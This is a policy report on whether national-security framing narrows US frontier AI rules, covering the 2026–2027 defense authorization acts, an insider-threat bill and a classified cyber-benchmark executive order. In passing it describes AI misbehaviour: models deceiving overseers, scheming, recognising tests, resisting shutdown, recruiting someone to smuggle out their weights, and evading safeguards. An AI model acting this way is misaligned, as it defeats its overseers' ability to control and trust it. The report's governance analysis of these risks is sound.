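# How national-security framing narrows the content of frontier AI rules

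## Security rules, safety rules and the claim to be tested

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The term has no single legal meaning because lawmakers define it differently. In the United States, many of the federal rules on frontier models have arrived as national-security measures, such as sections of defense bills, an executive order with a classified threshold, and an export-control order against one company. Critics object that these rules address the theft of models, Chinese access and help with weapons, but leave out models that go wrong by themselves and the harm that ordinary use does to the public. They add that classification hides the rules' results. The objection is partly about what the rules contain and partly about why they contain it, which is much harder to establish.

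### Where the danger comes from

Developers train a model by having a computer process very large amounts of data and adjust a long list of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A spy who copies the weights avoids that cost and needs only computers to run the model, whereas a spy who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to build the engine. Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Nobody can recall these open-weight models once they are released, and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

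*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, groups AI hazards by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, it is the user, such as a hacker who gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Theft belongs with misuse because the thief, like the hacker, wants a dangerous capability that the developer means to withhold. In misalignment, the humans may all be blameless, but the model knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for instance by giving its overseers a persuasive answer that it knows to be wrong. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

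Societal harms, such as discrimination, surveillance, damage to children and loss of work, can occur without an adversary. They come mostly from customers using a product much as its maker expected. Shah and colleagues classify harms that no single person or system could have prevented as "structural risks" and set them aside because a developer can do little about them alone. Fraud doesn't fit neatly among societal harms because it involves bad intent, and Bengio and colleagues list scams under malicious use. But fraud threatens customers and pensioners rather than the state, and security agencies seldom take an interest in it.

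The key distinction is whether the danger comes from an adversary, from the model or from ordinary use, but these sources can overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned model that recruits a criminal to smuggle out its weights. Their plan for containing misaligned models also borrows from computer security. The developer treats the model as an untrusted insider, limits what it can reach and monitors what it does. A rule that requires a company to guard its weights may therefore give some protection against misalignment without mentioning it, but it will not require anyone to look for misalignment. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. An examiner who is thinking only of human attackers has no particular reason to check whether a model can do this.

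The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and secure if it resists technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks. By those definitions, security is much narrower than safety. "National security" means the protection of the state, and official documents switch between all three meanings. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists as a priority getting different communities to share enough common ground when they discuss "AI security". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used two AI models to classify 883 policy documents by theme, and the models disagreed mainly over whether a document belonged under "safety and security" or "national security". An agency's name or a bill's title is therefore poor evidence of what a rule covers, which has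 to be judged from the duties the rule imposes.

### Why the rules travel in defense bills

Congress has put much of its AI legislation into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending but does not provide the money. Congress has moved away from authorizing most other spending in advance, and *Defense Lawmaking* (Chuzi, 2020) describes the defense bill as the striking exception. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, which is why it is called "must-pass". Its regular passage makes it a frequent vehicle for other committees' legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The final text for fiscal year 2027 came out on December 8, 2026, at 4,110 pages, as Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. Its nine divisions include a water-resources act and a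 forestry act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Other routes for AI legislation looked unpromising. "I don't see a megabill coming in on AI," Senator Mike Rounds said in Axios' *What's inside the Senate NDAA for tech* (2024). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, but negotiators left out a moratorium on state AI laws, as StateScoop reported in *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025). A provision added to the NDAA has to suit the people who manage a defense bill, and it may come out narrow for that reason alone, whatever its sponsors wanted.

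### Three kinds of secrecy

The critics who complain about hidden test results point to classification, but results can also be hidden in two other ways, which work quite differently.

Classification is a prohibition on disclosure, governed by *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009. *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from the National Archives' oversight office (ISOO), confirms that the order is still in force. Information can be classified only if an official with classification authority makes the decision, the government owns or controls the information or produced it or had it produced, and it falls within one of the order's listed categories. The official must also determine that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The three levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, the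 last for disclosures that could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Members of the public can ask for a review, and a panel of experts and senior officials decides the appeals. A company's private test of its own AI model does not by itself meet the ownership condition, so the government cannot classify it on that basis, though it can classify a score from a government laboratory.

Exemption from freedom-of-information law is a weaker limit on disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records on request, subject to nine exemptions. The Congressional Research Service (2020) explains that these exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but don't require them to. An agency may therefore still publish an exempt report unless another law forbids it, and so may the company that wrote it. *Nine Exemptions*, a reprint of the statutory wording by the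 Treasury bureau TTB, includes three that bear on AI. Exemption 1 covers properly classified matters. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Exemption 3 covers whatever another statute specifically withholds, so the drafters of an AI law can exempt reports made under it from FOIA requests without anyone having to classify them.

A company can keep information confidential without any official's involvement by not publishing it. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. If they give it to an agency, Exemption 4 may still protect it from disclosure. To withhold it under that exemption, the agency must show that the material is either a trade secret or commercial or financial information that was obtained from a person and is privileged or confidential. The Volpe Center, a Department of Transportation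 research center, sets out this test for people requesting its records.

How much of the complaint about secrecy is justified depends on these differences. If a developer keeps an evaluation private by choice, the national-security framing is not to blame, because a public-safety law that did not require publication would also have left it private.

### Securitization

The usual explanation of why framing affects the content of rules draws on *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In their account, an issue becomes a security issue through a declaration and its acceptance, and danger alone is not enough. A securitizing actor, typically a leader or institution with some authority, declares an existential threat to a referent object, meaning the thing that needs protection, such as the state. If the audience rejects the declaration, the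 actor has only attempted to securitize the issue. If the audience accepts it, exceptional measures such as emergency powers, secrecy and decisions by a few people become acceptable, though ordinary politics would have resisted them.

The theory does not address whether the threat is real, but its adherents hold that securitized subjects get attention out of proportion to the harm they do. They often compare terrorism with road accidents, which kill far more people but are left to ordinary traffic law.

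Applied to AI, the actor is a president or a congressional committee, the threat is a rival state with stolen model weights or an AI-assisted cyberattack, the referent object is the United States, and the audience is Congress, the courts and the companies. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, stresses that the move fails unless publics and legislatures tolerate the extraordinary response. It also notes that security agencies can classify information and restrict who may take part, which other regulators mostly cannot do. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in June 2026 by the London defense institute RUSI, makes the critics' case. It accepts that frontier AI warrants some security attention, but objects that a narrow few increasingly settle who may use these models, on terms outsiders cannot see. It contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office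 can also demand access to models but does so under published articles of a statute.

Securitization theory fits less well in two respects. The NDAA, a defense bill that has passed every year since 1961, is hardly an exceptional measure. Later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, answer that securitization also happens through bureaucratic routine, and their version of the theory suits the NDAA better. The more serious difficulty is that the theory explains how a decision gets made, in haste or by a small circle, but not which hazards the decision will cover. A president could declare misaligned AI an existential threat and classify the response, and this would be consistent with the theory. To explain why the rules' content would be narrow, critics need a further premise, roughly that security law and security agencies exist to deal with enemies and that the agencies will look for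 enemies when given a new problem. A misaligned model is an adversary in the engineer's sense, but it has no nationality. The premise is plausible, but it is also what is in dispute.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) suggests a rival prediction. It describes equating AI leadership with national security as a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation of any kind. If that is right, the framing should produce few rules rather than narrow ones, and a narrow rule might even be a sign that the argument had partly failed.

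### What a study of official texts found

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, took securitization theory to the documents. They wanted to know why the European Union, the United States and China all talk about AI safety and yet regulate so differently. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, among them the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and turned each jurisdiction's texts into a network of words. A window 15 words long slides through the text, and two terms count as neighbors when they fall inside the same window. The strength of a link is its normalized pointwise mutual information:

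NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] ÷ (−log₂ P(x, y))

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The measure is 0 if the two terms appear together as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always appear together. Guo and Zhang dropped links below 0, except for some involving essential terms such as "safety", which they kept based on raw counts. They then measured which terms had the most links and which were linked to other well-connected terms.

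Their main finding is that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things. In the EU texts, the closest neighbor of "safety" is "health" (0.517), which suggests that AI is seen as a product for officials to certify, much like a machine. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, is closest to "stability" (0.242). In the American texts, "safety" is close to "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342), both engineering terms, while "security" ranks tenth (0.154). The best-connected American terms are "risk", "right", "AI" and "privacy". On this evidence, American policy texts of the period did not treat AI safety chiefly as national security.

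The American result is weakly supported, though. "Safety" occurs 26 times in the US texts and "security" 25 times. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". Because each window is 15 words long, a single occurrence of a word produces 15 windows, so the main US association may rest on one sentence. The European one is much better supported, with "safety" and "health" sharing 715 windows. The only American document named in the study is an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, well before the measures that critics now complain about.

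Even with a larger corpus, a study of this design could not show that framing causes narrow rules. It records which words appear near each other, but it cannot compare the same rule written once as security law and once as safety law. The three jurisdictions differ in so many other ways that almost any cause would fit the pattern. Guo and Zhang attribute the pattern to "institutional logics", such as a market-liberal one in the United States, but they look for traces of those logics in the same texts, so the explanation and the evidence are not independent. They concede that policy texts are not enforcement and that their data are a snapshot. The method also cannot detect anything classified.

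### The claim, and what would count against it

This report tests a claim about frontier AI rules that Congress or the executive adopts as national-security measures. The claim is that their binding duties will concern theft, foreign access or weapons-relevant capabilities and omit misalignment and societal harms, and that classification will keep the results from the public. It is also that the national-security framing causes these limits, so a comparable rule written as public-safety law would cover more and publish more. The report tests the claim by asking five questions about each rule.

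1. Which hazard does the rule cover? The answer has to come from the operative provisions, since a preamble can mention anything.
2. Where does the hazard come from: an adversary, the model itself or ordinary use? This is a separate question because one hazard can have several sources. A cyberattack may begin with a foreign service that uses a model or with a model that nobody instructed.
3. Who is bound? A duty on the Pentagon's own purchases leaves a developer free in its dealings with everyone else.
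4. What must they do? Writing a report, submitting to a test and withholding a model from sale are very different burdens.
5. Who sees the results, and if the public does not, which of the three kinds of secrecy is responsible?

The clearest evidence against the claim would be a rule adopted as a security measure that requires someone to test for misalignment, prevent loss of control or publish test results. A rule that only tells a committee to study the subject would be weaker evidence because it binds nobody else. Public-safety laws would also weaken the claim if they had the same gaps or left test results equally hidden. Something other than the security framing would then explain the narrowness, perhaps developers' lobbying power or the difficulty of writing a legal duty about misalignment.

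The hardest objection is that causation can run the other way. Some people already want narrow rules and choose the language of security because it suits them. In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in May 2025, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, openly recommends concentrating on security threats partly because this takes regulators' attention off what he calls "boring AI". He also judges the approach far more politically viable than the alternatives. Where a sponsor reasons like that, the security framing accompanies the narrow content but doesn't cause it. Drafting history can sometimes show whether the framing narrowed a rule, if a bill began broad and lost its wider duties when it moved into security legislation. But for most rules the public has only the final text, and that isn't enough to tell.

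## The defense authorization acts for 2026 and 2027

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 is the first proper test of the critics' claim. Leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the final version without a formal conference and released it on December 8, 2025. The House passed it two days later, 312 to 112, the Senate passed it unchanged, 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it on December 18, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. This process left members who wanted a wider AI rule almost no chance to add one at the end.

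The act is 1,259 pages long (Kraus, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, 2026). Its main AI provisions are in two parts. Title XV, on cyber matters, covers the Pentagon and its suppliers, and a series of sections starting at 6601 covers the intelligence agencies. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text section by section. Its section numbers match those in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

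### Security duties on suppliers

Section 1513 comes close to what the critics describe. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to draw up a security framework for the AI systems that the Pentagon acquires and to make suppliers meet its requirements through the procurement rules. The framework covers a system's source code, model weights, training data and the software that tests whether it is trustworthy. The listed hazards include insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, and theft or accidental exposure. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of "national security systems", the legal term for computers used for purposes such as intelligence and military command.

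Congress also required the Pentagon to make security proportional to the national-security or foreign-policy danger that would arise if someone stole the technology or tampered with it. This measure of risk leaves out a model that behaves badly without any theft or tampering. The Secretary must also weigh the benefit of added security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* predicted that the language of national security would weaken rules of every kind, and this last requirement is some evidence for that, because Congress qualified even the duty to prevent theft.

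The rule covers every company with a Pentagon contract to develop, deploy, store or host AI. Its effect may spread further, because a company can hardly guard its model weights for the Pentagon and leave identical copies unguarded elsewhere. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, writes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it expects the rule to give vendors a market incentive to build security in from the start. But a developer without a defense contract owes nothing under section 1513, however capable its models are. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on classified networks and left out Anthropic, after a dispute over limits on military use of the company's models, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

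Section 1512 requires a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists threats that include tampering, jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards) and model extraction (copying a model by querying it at length). All the listed threats are attacks except data leakage, which can happen by accident.

Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. Any developer might find this guidance useful, including one that sells nothing to the government, but companies don't have to follow it. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), the NSA may work with companies "on a voluntary basis".

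### Foreign AI and foreign investment

Section 1532 restricts American forces' use of Chinese AI, whereas critics who list "Chinese access" among the subjects of security rules usually mean China's access to American models. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, the Pentagon had 30 days to order the removal of AI made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, or by High Flyer, the firm that funds it. The ban also covers AI from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake. Contractors may not use this AI in their work for the Pentagon, but the Secretary can waive the ban case by case for purposes such as research or mission-critical functions. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress imposed similar restrictions on the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE in the defense act for 2019.

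The ban depends on who made the model, so it covers a DeepSeek model with no faults but not an American model with serious ones. The enacted text is narrower than the Congressional Research Service's description of section 1532 as a general prohibition on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For companies based in those countries, or on certain US government watchlists, the Secretary is only required to "consider" issuing guidance against AI that poses a risk to national security. Contractors come under a wider ban only if the Secretary issues that guidance. Section 6604 separately removes DeepSeek's application from the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

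The same bill included the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which reaches much further into the private economy. It restricts American investment in AI, semiconductors and high-performance computing linked to "countries of concern", including China. Kraus calls it perhaps the most significant decoupling measure in the bill and notes that it authorizes $150 million a year for two years, about nine times what the Treasury requested annually in early 2024 to set up such a program.

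The investment law shows that Congress can use a defense bill to regulate beyond defense business. It puts duties on private investors who may never have dealt with the Pentagon, and it is aimed at China. This weakens the case that the AI provisions reach only the Pentagon and its suppliers because of what defense committees oversee, rather than because of the security framing. Kraus's survey of the act includes no comparable duty on developers over how their models behave.

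### Provisions that go beyond security

Section 1533 contains the act's most open-ended language about models. Congress named no particular hazard there and did not assume an adversary. By June 1, 2027, a team from across the Pentagon, led by its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, must produce a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) lists performance standards, documentation of how developers built the model, testing procedures, security requirements and "compliance with ethical principles" among the framework's contents. The Secretary must then use the framework to assess every "major" AI system by January 1, 2028.

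The section has weaknesses as a safety rule. It sets no pass mark for the assessment and does not bar a system that performs poorly. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still confined to research or testing are excluded. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few users and so escape the required assessment. They also doubt that a framework due 18 months after enactment can keep pace with developers who release new frontier models many times a year.

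Security bills can include rules on societal harms such as unfairness, even for the intelligence agencies. Section 6602 of the 2026 act requires the head of each agency to track and evaluate the AI that the agency buys or builds. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) lists safety, fairness, transparency, accountability and lawfulness among the qualities to be evaluated. Section 6603 adds standards for testing models against the same qualities, in proportion to risk. It also requires the agencies' AI policies to apply as far as possible to publicly available models that run on classified systems.

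The new testing rules leave out developers. Under AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, the rules have no effect on any department or agency outside the intelligence community. They also do not authorize officials to direct a vendor to alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint. Congress's examples of uses are machine translation, object detection and object recognition, all much older than frontier models. The people who could benefit from a fairness test here are those whose messages and faces the agencies process. The section does not protect job applicants rejected by commercial models or children who talk to chatbots.

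Loss of control appears in section 1535, which sets up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee is made up of senior Pentagon officials and officers, and it considers AI more advanced than anything that exists, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The enacted text doesn't define AGI, though Kraus found that an earlier version described systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence at most cognitive tasks. Much of the committee's work concerns adversaries, including their pursuit of AGI, but two of its tasks matter even when no attacker is involved. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) has it propose guardrails to keep "appropriate human decision making" in the use of advanced AI and assess "the capability for humans to override" such AI.

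The committee is weak evidence against the critics because it only studies and recommends, and it has no staff or budget of its own. Congress set a deadline of April 1, 2026 for establishing it. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that the Pentagon had done so, though the Pentagon had no duty to announce it. Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Secretary in March to ask about the committee, and his letter suggested a focus on competition with China.

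### Who sees the results

Most of these provisions lead to a document or briefing. The table shows who receives it and whether Congress required publication. It includes section 1061, which requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives its policy on autonomous weapons. That policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

| Section | What the Pentagon or agency produces | Who receives it | Rule on publication |
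|---|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Notice of each autonomous-weapons waiver, within 30 days | Congressional defense committees | Notice must be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed; no duty to publish |
| 1512 | Review of AI cybersecurity, due August 31, 2026 | House and Senate armed services committees | None |
| 1513 | Progress update, due June 2026 | Congressional defense committees | None |
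| 1533 | Briefing within 30 days of each milestone | Congressional defense committees | None |
| 1535 | Steering committee's report, due January 31, 2027 | Congressional defense committees | Unclassified part must go to the public |
| 6601 | Guidance on protecting AI | Agencies, researchers and companies, as the NSA director sees fit | Classified or unclassified |
| 6602 | Evaluation of each agency's own AI | No outside recipient | None |
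| 6603 | Testing standards | No outside recipient | None |

The complaint that classification hides the results applies only partly to these sections. None of them orders anyone to classify a test result. Congress required the Pentagon to inform congressional committees but mostly did not require it to inform the public. A citizen could still request an unclassified assessment under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Pentagon would need an exemption to refuse. Section 1535 requires a report on AGI by generals and admirals to be published, which is the opposite of what the critics would predict.

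Classification will still hide much in practice. Section 6603 has officials set standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test models before buying them. The officials choose whatever level of classification they think appropriate for these environments, and the test results are unlikely to become public. But the act also lets the Pentagon file away an unclassified assessment without publishing it, and the public would learn no more from that.

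### Can misalignment enter through "assessment"?

The word "misalignment" does not appear in the sections on AI security, assessment, the steering committee or the intelligence agencies. Section 1512 uses "alignment", but only to mean the agreement of Pentagon policies with industry frameworks. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) argues that the act can still cover misalignment. Apollo has a professional interest in whether it does, because it tests frontier models for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims and hides this from its overseers. It published what it called a preliminary reading six days before the president signed the act.

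Part of the argument rests on the security provisions. Apollo points out that a foreign service or a disloyal employee could poison a model's training data so that the model acts against its commanders' intentions. Rules against poisoning and tampering would then also be rules against misalignment. The argument holds for sabotage, but it is harder to apply to a model that develops the wrong aims in ordinary training, because a security officer who has ruled out intruders may well find nothing wrong with it.

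Section 1533 is more promising because it requires testing procedures without limiting what they test for. It does not prevent the approach that Apollo recommended earlier in 2025, in which the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would run scheming evaluations within their existing test programs for new systems. The agencies would also run control evaluations, which check whether safeguards hold even if the model tries to defeat them, and compare the results with failure rates that officials had set in advance.

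The clause on ethical principles may provide a firmer basis for addressing misalignment than the clause on testing does. The Congressional Research Service takes the ethics clause to refer to the Pentagon's existing AI principles. One of these, which Apollo Research calls governability, is that people can disengage or deactivate a model that shows unintended behavior. An assessor who applied this principle seriously would have to find out whether the model behaves in ways nobody intended and whether it resists being switched off. But the enacted text refers only to "ethical principles", and those principles are Pentagon policy, which a Secretary can rewrite.

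The act permits the Pentagon to test for misalignment but doesn't require it, and the people who will decide have instructions to move quickly. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with whatever slows AI down. In June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly, almost a year before the assessment framework is due. Kraus thinks the framework may focus less on safety than its text suggests.

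Congress and the Pentagon both treat military AI as a matter of national security, but Congress wrote a provision that leaves room for misalignment tests, while the Pentagon named misalignment as a problem and decided to accept the risk. Their shared framing can't explain this difference. An obvious possible explanation is that they differ in how much they want speed.

### Whether the second year widened the content

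The House Armed Services Committee reported its 2027 bill, H.R. 8800, on June 15, 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The Senate bill, S. 4784, has four divisions, covering defense, military construction, nuclear-weapons work at the Department of Energy, and funding (U.S. Congress, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). None is for the intelligence agencies, whose part of the 2026 act contained the duties on fairness and lawfulness.

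The most interesting House addition was a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A House Armed Services subcommittee print listed it first among the cyber provisions and also proposed a framework for rapidly deploying AI models. In security engineering, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use, but "incident" can be much broader. If it covers a model that fails or disobeys with no attacker present, the program would make the Pentagon collect evidence of misalignment, whether or not anyone used that term. However, Basumallik and colleagues describe the reporting as taking place within the department, so it would not require developers to report what their models do for other customers.

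Both chambers also took up human control of autonomous weapons, and on this subject the content of the rules did widen. The 2026 act had only required notice of waivers. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify which human commanders or operators are responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an AI system's use of force. The Senate version sets much more detailed rules, including minimum standards, but does not directly address the waivers. An autonomous weapon need not contain a frontier model, but both versions would impose binding duties concerning human control of a machine. Because national-security committees drafted them, these provisions are evidence against the idea that such committees consider only foreign enemies.

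Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would rewrite section 238 of the 2019 defense act, on the Pentagon's joint AI research and development. The amendment would have the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer lead that work. Because section 238 deals with what the Pentagon does, it would be a suitable place for a secure government project to build AGI, or for rules on guarding the project's weights, but much less suitable for duties on private developers.

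In the U.S. House of Representatives' compromise text of December 8, 2026, only one section in the procurement and research titles, section 234, has artificial intelligence in its heading. It creates a security pilot program for "automated data security posture management", software that tracks where an organization's sensitive data is and who can access it. The part of the research title where Harrigan wanted to insert the amendment has no section with the amendment's heading, though negotiators could have moved its language elsewhere. The compromise also has an intelligence division, which the Senate bill lacked. The full text of the later titles has not yet been checked for the incident program, the autonomous-weapons rules or new intelligence duties, so the comparison between the two years uses the committee versions.

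On that evidence, the second year's bills covered somewhat more kinds of failure but put hardly any new duties on developers. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* went further and called for robust guardrails on safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations, but it too dealt with the military's own use of AI. Basumallik and colleagues thought the 2027 bill could carry another attempt to override state AI laws, in which case a defense act would have narrowed rules that have nothing to do with defense.

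### The October 2026 bill on insider threats

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would require the Pentagon to issue reporting rules within 180 days for AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more. These contractors would have to disclose their security measures and who has access to their model weights, and certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate. A company that discovered a theft of weights would have 72 hours to report it.

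The provisions above are what critics of the security framing would expect, but Vincent found that the bill would also require companies to report cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or taken "unprompted autonomous actions", even if no outsider caused the behavior. A company would have seven days to report worrying behavior of this kind after discovering that the issue was material. If Congress passed the bill as Vincent describes it, developers would have to report misalignment to the government under a law that its sponsors present as protection against spies.

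The bill's title suggests how the two subjects came together. An insider threat is normally an employee who abuses legitimate access, and Shah and colleagues proposed guarding against a possibly misaligned model in the same way. Security officials who think of the model as an insider can use their existing procedures to deal with misalignment. This challenges the premise that security agencies will always look for a foreign enemy, because their manuals already included insider threats, and the concept doesn't require the insider to be human.

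The bill would still leave gaps. It would require companies to report what they discover but, by Vincent's account, not to test for it, so a company that ran no tests would have little to report. The reports would go to the Pentagon. The regulations would also have to serve the purpose of protecting against risks "arising from the security practices of such contractors", and if the Pentagon were rushed, it could read that phrase narrowly and ask only about basic security measures such as locks and passwords.

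The sponsors gave different reasons for wanting it. Banks told Vincent that adversaries were working to steal American technology, and Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* reports that he described similar reporting language in the defense bill and raised concerns about Chinese nationals in US AI labs. Gillibrand worried that the Pentagon was deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". One reporting duty could satisfy both senators, which may be why a bill about insider threats also covers the models' behavior.

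## The June 2026 executive order and its classified model review

The defense acts put most of their duties on the Pentagon and its suppliers. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It concerns developers of the most capable models, whether or not they sell to the government. Most of the order is about defending computer networks. In it, Trump told agencies to harden their own systems, set up a clearinghouse for newly found software flaws, and prioritize prosecuting crimes that people commit with AI. Section 3 deals with frontier models. It comes closer than anything in the defense acts to what the critics describe, because an intelligence agency uses a secret test to decide which models matter.

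### How section 3 works

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. This one measures "advanced cyber capabilities", a phrase the order does not define. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) gives the example of finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities at scale. The agencies also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The agencies need only consult the Commerce Department, although its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, was already testing frontier models.

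The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Pentagon. The wording leaves it unclear whether the Director sets the threshold or judges each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that one official sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside check for errors. The order provides no appeal and its last section says it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has to persuade the NSA itself.

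The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The public may wait longer, because the 30 days end when those partners get the model. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the order leaves open when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension and what happens when time runs out. OpenAI had already delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks that summer, after talks with the administration.

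The order does not limit what officials may look for during the 30 days. They could test a covered model for deception or for resistance to being switched off, much as the Pentagon could under section 1533 of the 2026 defense act, but neither the order nor the act requires such tests.

Developers and officials then choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and elsewhere in the order Trump mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A bank that gets a powerful model early can find and fix its own security flaws before criminals have the same tool, but it also gets a head start on its competitors. De Mooy put the number of organizations with access at roughly 100 in early August, and the government had published no criteria for joining them.

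Under its last part, section 3 cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That limit applies only to section 3, and the order leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* lists procurement, research funding and classified contracts as further means of government pressure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

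The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps. Both could happen, because a company that wants federal contracts will find it hard to refuse, while one that needs nothing from the federal government can stay out. The order's binding duties fall on agencies, and no developer is legally required to submit a model.

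### What a cyber test misses

Under section 3, a model counts as a covered frontier model only if its hacking ability reaches the NSA's threshold. A model below that threshold is not covered even if it could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, lies to its overseers, encourages teenagers to harm themselves or ranks job applicants by race. Hickok objects that the order leaves out privacy, civil liberties and public safety.

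The definition is even narrower than the critics' claim implies. Biological weapons are as much a national-security matter as cyberattacks, so the security framing can't explain why section 3 omits them. The choice of agency might explain it, since the NSA's expertise is in computer networks, but Trump may equally have picked the NSA because he wanted a cyber test. The omission may matter less in practice because general-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, so a model that is very good at hacking may well be good at biology too. Officials would then have access to it, but the benchmark would give them no reason to ask about pathogens.

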